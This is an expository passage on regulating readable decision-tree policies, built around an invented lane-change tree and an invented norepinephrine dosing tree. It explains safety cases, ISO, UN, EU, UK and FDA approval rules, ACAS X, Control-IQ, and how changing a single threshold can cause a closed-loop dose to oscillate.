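Here is one more invented tree that nobody should put in a car. It decides whether a car on a motorway may move into the next lane:

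- If the vehicle behind in the new lane is at most 15 m away, stay.
- Otherwise, if that vehicle would catch up within 6 seconds at present speeds, stay.
- Otherwise, if the vehicle ahead in the new lane is at most 30 m away, stay.
- Otherwise, change lane.

The second question uses the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A lane change takes four seconds, and the car keeps its speed throughout.

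The safety case is central to the draft UN rules on automated driving, according to a law firm's analysis, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A very short one for this tree might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle behind never comes within 5 m during a lane change |
| Operating conditions | Motorways without roadworks, dry weather, daylight, own speed 80 to 110 km/h |
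| Hazards | A fast vehicle behind; a vehicle the sensors miss; another vehicle moving into the same space; a computer fault |
| Evidence | A proof about the tree, sensor tests, simulation in several kinds of traffic, supervised driving |
| Remaining doubt | Drivers who accelerate, vehicles beyond sensor range, traffic from a third lane |

To prove this, let g be the gap to the vehicle behind and c its closing speed. The car changes lane only if g is above 15 m and g/c is above 6 seconds, so c is less than g/6. After four seconds the gap is g − 4c, which is more than g − 4g/6, or g/3, and therefore more than 5 m. If the vehicle behind is not closing, the gap doesn't shrink.

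The algebra is sound, but it assumes that the other driver keeps a steady speed. A driver 16 m behind and closing at 2.5 m/s could accelerate at 2 m/s² to shut the gap and reach the car in about three seconds.

The argument also assumes that the sensors detect everything that matters. If the rear radar has a range of 80 m, the tree has no information about a vehicle just beyond that range, and one closing at 20 m/s would arrive as the manoeuvre ends. The radar gives six seconds' notice only of vehicles closing at up to 80/6, or 13.3 m/s (48 km/h). If the car itself must travel at 80 km/h or more, the argument covers following vehicles at up to 128 km/h. The manufacturer would have to fit a longer-range radar, raise the minimum speed, or show that faster traffic is rare enough on the permitted roads.

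The claim is also too weak, because the tree can meet its specification even when another driver has to prevent a crash. A vehicle that starts 80 m behind and closes at 13 m/s is 28 m away after four seconds, and its driver must then brake immediately at 3 m/s² to avoid a collision. An assessor should look for this kind of gap first, because evidence for the claim as written would not reveal it.

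### Where a tree saves work

Engineers have to link each part of a safety-related program to the requirement that explains it. That is easy with this tree, because an assessor can check which hazard each leaf addresses. The second "stay" leaf, for example, is there because of fast vehicles behind. The assessor can also see that no leaf addresses traffic from a third lane.

How much work a tree saves in approval depends on who made it. Nobody chose the thousands of leaves in the distilled half-cheetah tree for a stated reason, so an engineer could trace every path through such a tree without finding a requirement that the path was meant to meet.

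Changes to a tree are also easier to review. If the manufacturer raises the limit in the second question from 6 to 7 seconds, the tree's action can change only when the time to collision is above 6 and at most 7 seconds, and only from changing lane to staying. Retraining a neural network could change its action in any situation, so engineers would have to search for the differences.

None of this reduces the work on perception. A tree and a neural network that use the same radar need the same tests of whether it detects a motorcycle behind a van, and the same exposure to rare traffic. If the specification omits the third lane, an assessor could spot the omission by reading the tree, but the earlier experiments on whether people notice errors in models they can see suggest that she may not.

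### Standards for faults and for hazards without faults

Four industry documents are particularly relevant to a decision-tree driving policy. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and each covers a different part of the problem.

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a memory error that turns "stay" into "change lane". Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (up to 3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. An unintended lane change into fast traffic could get the maximum on all three scales, which would make it level D, the strictest. For level D, the standard suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, along with demanding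 methods for software design and testing.

The short-range radar is a hazard even though it works as its makers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which come from limits of the intended design or from foreseeable misuse. It classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. The manufacturer fixes the known hazards, then searches for unknown ones until there is good reason to think that few remain. The stress tests described earlier are one way to search. The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide when to stop and to justify that decision.

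UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, lists the many topics that an autonomous vehicle's safety case must address, from sensors and maps to maintenance and passengers' behaviour. It calls for independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving. It also calls for manufacturers to choose safety performance indicators, measurements that would show after launch if part of the safety case was wrong.

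ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to artificial intelligence in vehicles. It covers requirements for the AI component, the selection and checking of its data, testing, and monitoring in use. A tree that CART grows from a driver's log needs these checks because the log may lack dangerous situations, as the one in the earlier example did. An engineer who writes the same tree by hand has no training data to check but must still justify the thresholds.

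### Full code coverage and the crash it misses

ISO 26262 recommends measuring how much of a program the tests exercise. One such measure is branch coverage, the share of branches that at least one test takes. The invented driving tree, with thresholds at 10 and 30 m, has two questions and four branches. Tests at 5, 20 and 40 m take all four, so branch coverage is 100%.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter. The standard highly recommends it for level D, and aviation authorities expect it for the most critical aircraft software. When a decision combines several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Suppose a programmer writes the tree's middle leaf as one combined test, "slow if the gap is above 10 m and at most 30 m":

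| Gap | Above 10 m? | At most 30 m? | Slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | no | yes | no |
| 20 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 40 m | yes | no | no |

The tests at 5 and 20 m produce both results, so they give full branch coverage of this decision. But they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the second condition. MC/DC also requires the test at 40 m, which differs from the one at 20 m only in that condition. For a decision with n independent conditions, MC/DC requires at least n + 1 tests. In the original tree, each question has a single condition, so branch coverage and MC/DC require the same tests.

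Even then, the three tests are weak. If someone mistypes the first threshold as 15 m, all three still pass. Testers would need to try gaps on each side of the intended threshold, such as 10 and 10.1 m, to catch the mistake.

With those tests added, the tree still crashes into the stationary car it approaches at 20 m/s in the worked example, even though every leaf gives the action its designer specified. The designer mistakenly left speed out of the tree, and coverage can't reveal that omission because it counts only the branches that exist. Each test also checks a single decision, while the crash develops over about 30 decisions. Coverage is useful evidence that the software matches its design, and it is easy to obtain for a tree, but it doesn't show whether the design is safe, so it belongs under faults in the safety case.

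### The UN regulation

A UN forum on vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 for the first global rules on fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the driving system after launch. It must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

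The forum adopted the rules as both a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, such as the United States, China and Canada, can choose to put into national law.

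The binding version is not yet in force in late 2026. According to a treaty notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the process to take about a month, but an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027.

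Manufacturers will also have to wait to learn what counts as enough evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), from a site that tracks vehicle rules, records that the official guidance may be adopted in March 2027. The working group plans further amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

The UN regulation gives readable policies no special treatment. Sidley notes that the draft mandated no specific technology and set no numerical performance limits. Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated vehicles quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the adopted regulation "technology neutral". A tree can still help its manufacturer because parts of the required safety case take less work to write and check.

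Future UN guidance on AI may treat trees differently from networks. A draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs defines AI-based systems as "connectionist systems" (neural networks and similar designs) trained by machine learning. Under that definition, a learned decision tree would not count as AI, although the network that supplies its measurements would. The forum expects a formal version in June 2027, so the definition could still change. Excluding trees from the definition would be a poor reason to skip the checks on a tree's training data.

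### Approval in the EU, Britain and the United States

The EU already has binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which lets authorities approve the automated driving system of fully automated vehicles for three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. The lane-change tree could form part of a lorry that drives itself between two depots, but the regulation does not cover a private car that drives itself anywhere.

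The regulation defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Its definition of operational safety includes missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer can't limit its safety case to component faults. For the automated driving system (ADS), the application file must describe the sensors, the software architecture, the tests and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". A manufacturer could provide part of that last item by attaching the tree. The regulation's articles don't favor policies that people can read.

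The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to background reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, manufacturers had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, and the Commission decided to lift the limit first for valet parking. The change took effect on 24 March (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026). The EU AI Act leaves vehicles largely to type-approval rules such as these.

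In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and planned small passenger services from spring 2026. The Act doesn't require a readable policy, although a readable policy would be easier for inspectors to reconstruct when they investigate incidents under the Act.

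The United States has no federal approval step of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. According to Sidley, the standards must be specific and objective. That requirement suits a measured braking distance much better than an argument about acceptable risk. Many of the standards also assume a human driver. In *Technical Translation Research* (2025), NHTSA asked for comments on a review of how 81 of its standards apply to vehicles with automated driving systems and other new designs.

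The UN template does not change American law automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft, including its requirement for a safety case, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules. For now, subject to state permits, an American company could put the lane-change tree on the road without showing a federal agency a safety case. Federal authorities would step in mainly after something went wrong.

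### ACAS X, a policy that aviation authorities approved

Aviation already has an approved policy that was computed by optimisation. It is used in ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision and advise them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. ACAS X succeeds TCAS, whose logic experts wrote as a large set of rules. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory began developing the approach for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the late 2000s.

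In the version for large aircraft, the state includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, and the advice already in force. The designers gave a very high cost to a near collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller costs to alerts and changes of advice. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach:

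J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

Here J(s, a) is the total expected cost of giving advice a in state s, c is the immediate cost, and P is the probability of reaching the next state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the next piece of advice a′. The results are stored in large tables. About once a second in flight, the system looks up the costs for its estimated current state and chooses the advice with the lowest expected cost.

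Pilots do not always follow the advice, so the designers included uncertain pilot responses in the model. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

The table has millions of entries, too many for anyone to read, so engineers reviewed the model and the costs, then tested the advice in millions of simulated encounters based on radar recordings of real traffic. They compared near collisions and needless alerts with those under TCAS, and changed the costs when the system behaved badly. Test flights began in 2013. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) developed adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier for cars, to find near collisions in prototypes of ACAS X.

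Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) proved which advice is safe in which positions, assuming that the other aircraft keeps a steady course and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a certain acceleration. They then compared the result with the actual tables and found states in which a version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. Such a conflict doesn't always mean a collision, because the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. The researchers therefore extended the proof to cover advice that is unsafe if it stays the same but still leaves time for a correction.

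In 2018, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a common standard for the large-aircraft version, containing the algorithms, tables and tests. In 2020, the FAA issued a technical order that manufacturers must meet to have their equipment approved. Approval did not depend on a proof that collisions are impossible. Aircraft makers still need separate approval to install the equipment.

The ACAS X precedent weakens the case for requiring readability, since regulators accepted tables that nobody can read in place of expert-written rules. It supports a fixed policy, which a tree also provides. But ACAS X had advantages that a driving tree would lack. Aircraft report their altitude by transponder, encounters usually involve only two aircraft, and the designers had years of radar data and an existing system to compare with. ACAS X is also a backup to air traffic control, whereas a driving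 tree may be the only system choosing the car's actions.

### Monitoring after launch

The EU regulation distinguishes monitoring, in which the manufacturer collects evidence of how the system performs on the road, from reporting that evidence to the authorities. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules also require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. In the United States, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, and narrowed the order in 2025.

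Crash reports alone would be slow to reveal a fault in the lane-change tree. The manufacturer can find one sooner by counting how often the assumptions in the safety case fail. For each lane change, the car should record the measurements, the leaf the tree reached, the software version, and the smallest gap during the next four seconds.

Suppose the safety case allows for one lane change in 10,000 in which the vehicle behind comes within 5 m. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each change lanes ten times a day should have about 30 such events in a month. If there are 60, the probability of seeing that many by chance is about one in a million, so the manufacturer has strong evidence, before anyone has been hurt, that its assumption is wrong. The leaf and measurements recorded for each event can help find the cause. If most of the events involve vehicles that first appeared at 80 m, the radar is probably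 at fault.

The log has to include more than the tree's inputs. If the sensors missed a motorcycle, those inputs will show an empty lane and the tree's decision will look correct. Camera footage or a report from the motorcyclist may be the only evidence of the error.

Authorities have not yet settled how strictly manufacturers must respond to occurrences after launch. A proposal for the UN guidance would require manufacturers to analyse every occurrence, but would allow for analyses that lead to no corrective action. That seems reasonable for a single near miss, but a manufacturer that repeatedly finds nothing to correct should have to explain why its original risk estimate still holds.

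### Approval after a change to the tree

If the manufacturer responds by raising the limit in the second question from 6 to 7 seconds, it changes only one number in the code, but the change affects the safety case because that number determines when the car enters another lane. Under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, manufacturers must record each update and assess whether it affects an approved system. If it does, the approval authority must extend the approval or grant a new one before the update is released. The EU regulation for automated driving gives approval-relevant software its own identification number so that an authority can tell which version it approved.

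The working group for the new UN regulation has listed "system updates and thresholds" among its subjects for further work, so manufacturers can't yet be certain how large a change can be before it triggers a fuller assessment.

For the lane-change tree, the first part of the review takes minutes. The proof still holds, with a larger margin, because a car with more than 7 seconds to collision is still at least 3g/7, or 6.4 m, away after four seconds. The branch tests need one new boundary value. But if the radar's range is still 80 m, it now gives enough notice only of vehicles closing at up to 11.4 m/s, which lowers the highest follower speed the argument covers from 128 to 121 km/h. An engineer who looked only at the tree would see a more cautious policy and miss the problem with the radar's range.

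The car will also wait longer for a gap. It may spend more time behind slow lorries, or reach the end of a closing lane and stop there. The old road miles included few such cases, so the manufacturer has to rerun the closed-loop simulations, especially in dense traffic. It could then release the change to a small part of the fleet and compare those cars with the rest. If the tree came from a learning algorithm and the manufacturer retrains it instead of editing one threshold, the review could be much larger, because a new question at the root would invalidate nearly all of the old argument about individual leaves.

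## What approval of a clinical tree would require

How a treatment tree is regulated depends more on who or what carries out its actions than on the questions it contains. The publisher of a paper flowchart normally needs no approval, but a company that sells the same tree as software often needs it. If the software controls a drug pump, the company has to show that the whole closed loop is safe.

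### One tree in three forms

Here is an invented tree for a patient in septic shock who is already on norepinephrine. Nobody should use it. It runs every ten minutes:

- If the mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg, raise the dose by 0.02 μg/kg/min.
- Otherwise, if the pressure is above 75 mm Hg, lower the dose by 0.02 μg/kg/min.
- Otherwise, keep the dose.

The table gives the tree's likely legal position in each form.

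| | Paper flowchart | Software that advises a nurse | Software that sets the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the dose | nurse | nurse | pump |
| United States | normally not a device | a device, mainly because the decision is urgent | a device |
| EU device law | normally not a device | class III, the strictest, or possibly IIb | class III |
| EU AI Act, if an algorithm learned the tree | does not apply | high-risk duties from August 2028 | high-risk duties from August 2028 |

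The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), written by representatives of the EU's member states, draws the clearest line between paper and software. It defines software as instructions that process input data and create output data. A web page that takes the patient's blood pressure and returns a dose fits this definition, but a printed chart or a PDF of it does not, because neither processes data. One of the group's examples of a medical device is an app that calculates doses of blood thinners from test results.

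Whether software is a medical device depends only on its intended purpose, not on its risk of harm. Device law can therefore cover a fairly harmless calculator but not a dangerous paper chart. The hospital and its staff are still responsible for the care they give using the chart, and they need the same clinical evidence for its thresholds.

### The American exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A law from December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria:

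1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from other measuring systems.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

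FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria. FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. Critics had argued that the 2022 version added conditions with no clear basis in the law, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington. The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to judge which products FDA intends to oversee.

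The advisory form of the norepinephrine tree would probably fail the first criterion because it receives a new blood pressure every ten minutes. FDA counts a single blood pressure result as medical information but regards repeated measurements as a pattern. One of its examples of a device analyses heart rate and oxygen readings taken every hour.

Each leaf also gives one specific action, which FDA considers a directive that goes beyond supporting a recommendation. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that recommends a particular antibiotic can qualify. The norepinephrine tree probably can't, because a doctor might reasonably give fluids or vasopressin instead.

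A designer could replace the single action at each leaf with a ranked list of options, which FDA accepts as a recommendation. But the clinician would then choose the action, so the program would no longer be a policy, and earlier estimates of patient outcomes under the tree would not apply.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) notes that the government can bring exempt software back under device law if it finds, after a public comment period, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

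### Urgent decisions

In 2022 FDA treated support for urgent decisions as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency has dropped this reading but still considers urgency under the independent-review criterion. FDA reasons that a professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and so is more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Software for urgent decisions also can't benefit from the more lenient policy on single recommendations, because that policy requires software to meet the independent-review criterion.

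FDA gives several pairs of similar programs that differ mainly in urgency:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after trauma |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate care |

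An online version of the Canadian C-Spine Rule resembles the back-pain example because its patients have also just been injured. But FDA gives no example about neck imaging, and doctors can usually keep the neck still while they decide.

FDA's reasoning also fits a short tree less well than a complicated program, since a doctor can check three questions in seconds. She can't review the studies behind them that quickly, but she could have read them months earlier. Asking whether users have studied the rule in advance might be more sensible, but FDA states plainly in its guidance that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the criterion.

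### Thresholds from data the doctor can't see

The hypothetical tree for high blood pressure, with thresholds of 140 mm Hg and age 55, is for a less urgent decision. Suppose a company chose both thresholds using the private records of 50,000 patients. Doctors could read every question in the tree, but they wouldn't know why the age threshold is 55 rather than 50 or 60.

The company would need to give doctors more than the tree itself. FDA recommends that it also describe, in plain language, how it developed the algorithm, what data it used, and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. Doctors should be able to judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. The recommendation applies to proprietary software too, although FDA does not ask companies to publish the patient records.

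One of FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its use is not urgent. FDA still counts it as a device, because doctors can't tell which facts from the record it uses or which of them influenced the advice. A visible tree would show both. But the label also omits whether the development and validation data were independent and how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, and a visible tree would not supply that information.

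The company could report how many patients were close to the age threshold of 55, how much worse the tree did with a threshold of 50 or 60, and how it performed on a separate group of patients. This matters because a doctor could not tell from reading the finished septic-shock tree from Boston that it was unstable.

The legal criterion is whether the software is intended to let doctors review its advice, and it does not require proof that they do. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, and the apartment-price experiments suggest that these tests should include planted errors.

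### The European classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to check the manufacturer's evidence. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

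- class III if such a decision could cause death or an irreversible decline in health
- class IIb if it could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention
- class IIa otherwise

The Medical Device Coordination Group interprets this as what is reasonably likely to happen if the software's information is wrong. Too little norepinephrine can kill a patient in shock, so the advisory tree would be in class III on a literal reading. The manufacturer might argue for class IIb because a nurse makes the final decision, and the group does consider how much the decision depends on the software's information.

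The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a professional can review. An online version of the C-Spine Rule could wrongly clear a patient who is then irreversibly paralysed, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put it in the strictest class. The same three questions need no approval when used on paper.

The pump version's classification is clearer. Rule 22 puts therapeutic devices in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the patient's treatment, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example.

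### When the AI Act applies

The EU AI Act adds duties if the tree counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems based only on rules that people defined. A tree that CART grew from patient records would probably count, while one that doctors wrote would not. It is less clear whether a rule like the C-Spine Rule would count, because its developers used an algorithm to help choose the questions and then kept the resulting rule fixed.

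An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The manufacturer must then:

- manage risks throughout the product's life
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data
- keep technical documents and automatic logs
- give users clear instructions and let people oversee the system
- show that it is accurate, robust and secure

A readable tree makes the instructions and the oversight easier. It does not help to show that the data were representative.

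The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The starting date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage, so a learned tree that ranks emergency patients could fall into both groups. In that case, the manufacturer would follow the assessment procedure in device law.

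The Omnibus also lets manufacturers include the AI requirements in their existing quality systems, and the Commission can limit AI duties that device law already covers equally well. Notified bodies for medical devices may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for an 18-month period that ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. Their association, Team-NB, warns in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that they may need a completely new designation. A manufacturer should therefore check early that its notified body will be able to do the assessment.

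The rules may change again before 2028. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the main framework for these products, according to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly and the Commission would instead write AI requirements into device law.

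### The position in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device law. Under the 2002 regulations, much advisory software is in class I, so the manufacturer can declare compliance without an outside check. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Software that controls a pump is in the same class as the pump.

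In England, the health service has its own safety standards for software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, similar in purpose to the safety case for a vehicle.

### What the manufacturer has to show

Two international standards cover most of the engineering evidence. They are formally voluntary, but authorities in all these places accept them as a normal way to show that a device meets the law.

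Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, and keeps checking after release. For the pump version of the tree, one hazard is a loose arterial line that makes the pressure read 20 mm Hg. The pump would then raise the dose every ten minutes, adding 0.24 μg/kg/min in two hours, whatever the patient's real pressure.

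Suppose the line fails once in 200 patient-days, the device detects 99% of failures, and one in ten undetected failures does serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 1 in 200,000 patient-days. If hospitals used the pump for 30,000 patient-days a year, they could expect one serious injury about every seven years. The standard does not set an acceptable rate, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 simulated line failures without a miss to support the 99% detection rate.

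The standard also sets an order for reducing risks. A safer design, such as a cap on how fast the dose can rise, comes first. Protective measures such as alarms come next, and warnings in the manual come last. If the pump loses the signal, it should probably hold the last reliable dose and call a nurse, because norepinephrine wears off within minutes and the patient's pressure could collapse if the pump stopped.

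IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, from written requirements to testing, release and repairs. Its class C is for software whose failure could contribute to death or serious injury, and manufacturers must assume when choosing the class that the failure will happen. The pump's tree would be in class C unless something outside the software, such as a hardware limit on the dose, reduced the possible harm. The tree is small enough to test easily, but the tests show only that the program follows its requirements, not that 65 mm Hg is the right number. The proof that succeeded despite an impossible urine threshold had the same limitation.

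Clinical evidence has to fill that gap. For software, regulators commonly ask three questions: whether the measurement is related to the condition, whether the program calculates its output correctly, and whether using that output benefits patients as claimed. Low blood pressure clearly matters in septic shock, and testers can check the tree's arithmetic in minutes. Benefit to patients is much harder to establish, for the reasons given in the discussion of trials.

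A closed-loop device also needs evidence about how its control loop behaves. IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for devices that automatically control a bodily measurement, covers how far the measurement overshoots its target, how long it takes to settle, and what the device does when it loses its signal. The manufacturer has to test all three with slow and fast responders, delayed readings and sudden changes in the patient's condition.

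### An insulin controller that FDA authorised

Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, adjusts an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. FDA authorised it in December 2019. Every five minutes, it predicts the user's glucose 30 minutes ahead and, in its normal mode, acts on fixed thresholds:

- below 70 mg/dL: stop the background insulin
- from 70 to 112.5 mg/dL: reduce it
- from 112.5 to 160 mg/dL: keep the user's usual rate
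- above 160 mg/dL: increase it, and above 180 mg/dL possibly give an extra dose, at most once an hour

The controller uses formulas to calculate the prediction and the size of each change, so it resembles the driving trees that have a formula at each leaf. Users still have to enter their meals into the pump.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 112 people to the controller and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without it. The share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day, with a 95% interval from 9 to 14 points.

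Nobody in the trial had severe low blood sugar. One person using the controller developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin, after a fault in the insulin tubing. The controller group had about 56 person-years of use, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5 severe lows per 100 person-years. The trial is much stronger evidence of better glucose control than of safety from rare events, which is one reason to monitor the device after release.

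A norepinephrine controller would be harder to test than an insulin controller. Developers of insulin controllers can replace animal tests with a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, which FDA has accepted for this purpose since 2008. They can also measure a useful outcome, glucose, within hours. A norepinephrine trial could quickly show whether the pump keeps blood pressure between 65 and 75 mm Hg, but not whether more patients survive.

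### What good reports should contain

Regulators and hospitals can only judge a study if it reports what the researchers did. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. It covers the source of the data, missing values, sample size, performance in different groups of patients, and whether other researchers can obtain the model and code. The checklist suits a diagnostic rule such as the C-Spine Rule, but it does not cover everything about a treatment tree, because a model can predict deaths accurately without showing which drug would prevent them.

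DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. Its 17 AI-specific items include how users interacted with the system, how often they followed its advice, what errors occurred, and whether the developers changed the system during the study. A report on the norepinephrine tree would therefore have to disclose any threshold that was changed partway through the study.

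Neither checklist sets a standard of performance. A study can report every item and still show that a tree is harmful.

### Changing one threshold from 65 to 70

A tree can become less suitable without any change to its code, because patients, equipment or other treatments change. This is called drift. For example, a hospital might begin to treat more people with long-standing high blood pressure, and the manufacturer might want to raise the tree's lower limit to 70 mm Hg for everyone.

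Some evidence supports higher pressures in these patients. *High versus Low Blood-Pressure Target in Patients with Septic Shock* (Asfar, Meziani and colleagues, 2014) compared a target of 80 to 85 mm Hg with one of 65 to 70. Deaths did not differ significantly, but fewer people with chronic high blood pressure needed kidney support with the higher target. Irregular heart rhythms were more common with the higher target. The trial did not compare limits of 65 and 70, so the manufacturer would still need its own evidence.

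In the United States, the manufacturer could have prepared for this with a predetermined change control plan. If FDA authorises such a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. American law allows these plans for devices in general, so the tree doesn't have to count as AI. FDA's guidance for AI software asks for three parts, which might look like this:

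| Part of the plan | Content for the norepinephrine tree |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | The lower limit may move between 60 and 70 mm Hg; the questions, dose steps, drug and patient group stay the same |
| Method for each change | Test readings on both sides of the new limit, rerun the closed-loop tests, check patient outcomes, inform users, and keep the old version ready |
| Effects of the changes | More norepinephrine and possibly more irregular heart rhythms; better blood flow to the kidneys in some patients |

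The plan should also set pass marks, for example that the dose must not keep switching up and down in a stable patient.

A change to 70 is within the permitted range. It affects only pressures from 65 up to 70, where the tree now raises the dose instead of leaving it unchanged. If a fifth of readings fall there, the action changes in about 29 of the 144 decisions made each day.

The new limit passes the tests of single decisions but fails in the closed loop. Suppose that each dose step changes a particular patient's pressure by 7 mm Hg within ten minutes:

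| Time (min) | Pressure and action with limits of 65 and 75 | Pressure and action with limits of 70 and 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64, raise | 69, raise |
| 10 | 71, keep | 76, lower |
| 20 | 71, keep | 69, raise |
| 30 | 71, keep | 76, lower |

With the old limits, the pressure settles after one step. With the new limits, one step moves it across the whole 5 mm Hg range between them, so the pump raises and lowers the dose indefinitely. A nurse using the advisory version would probably notice and stop.

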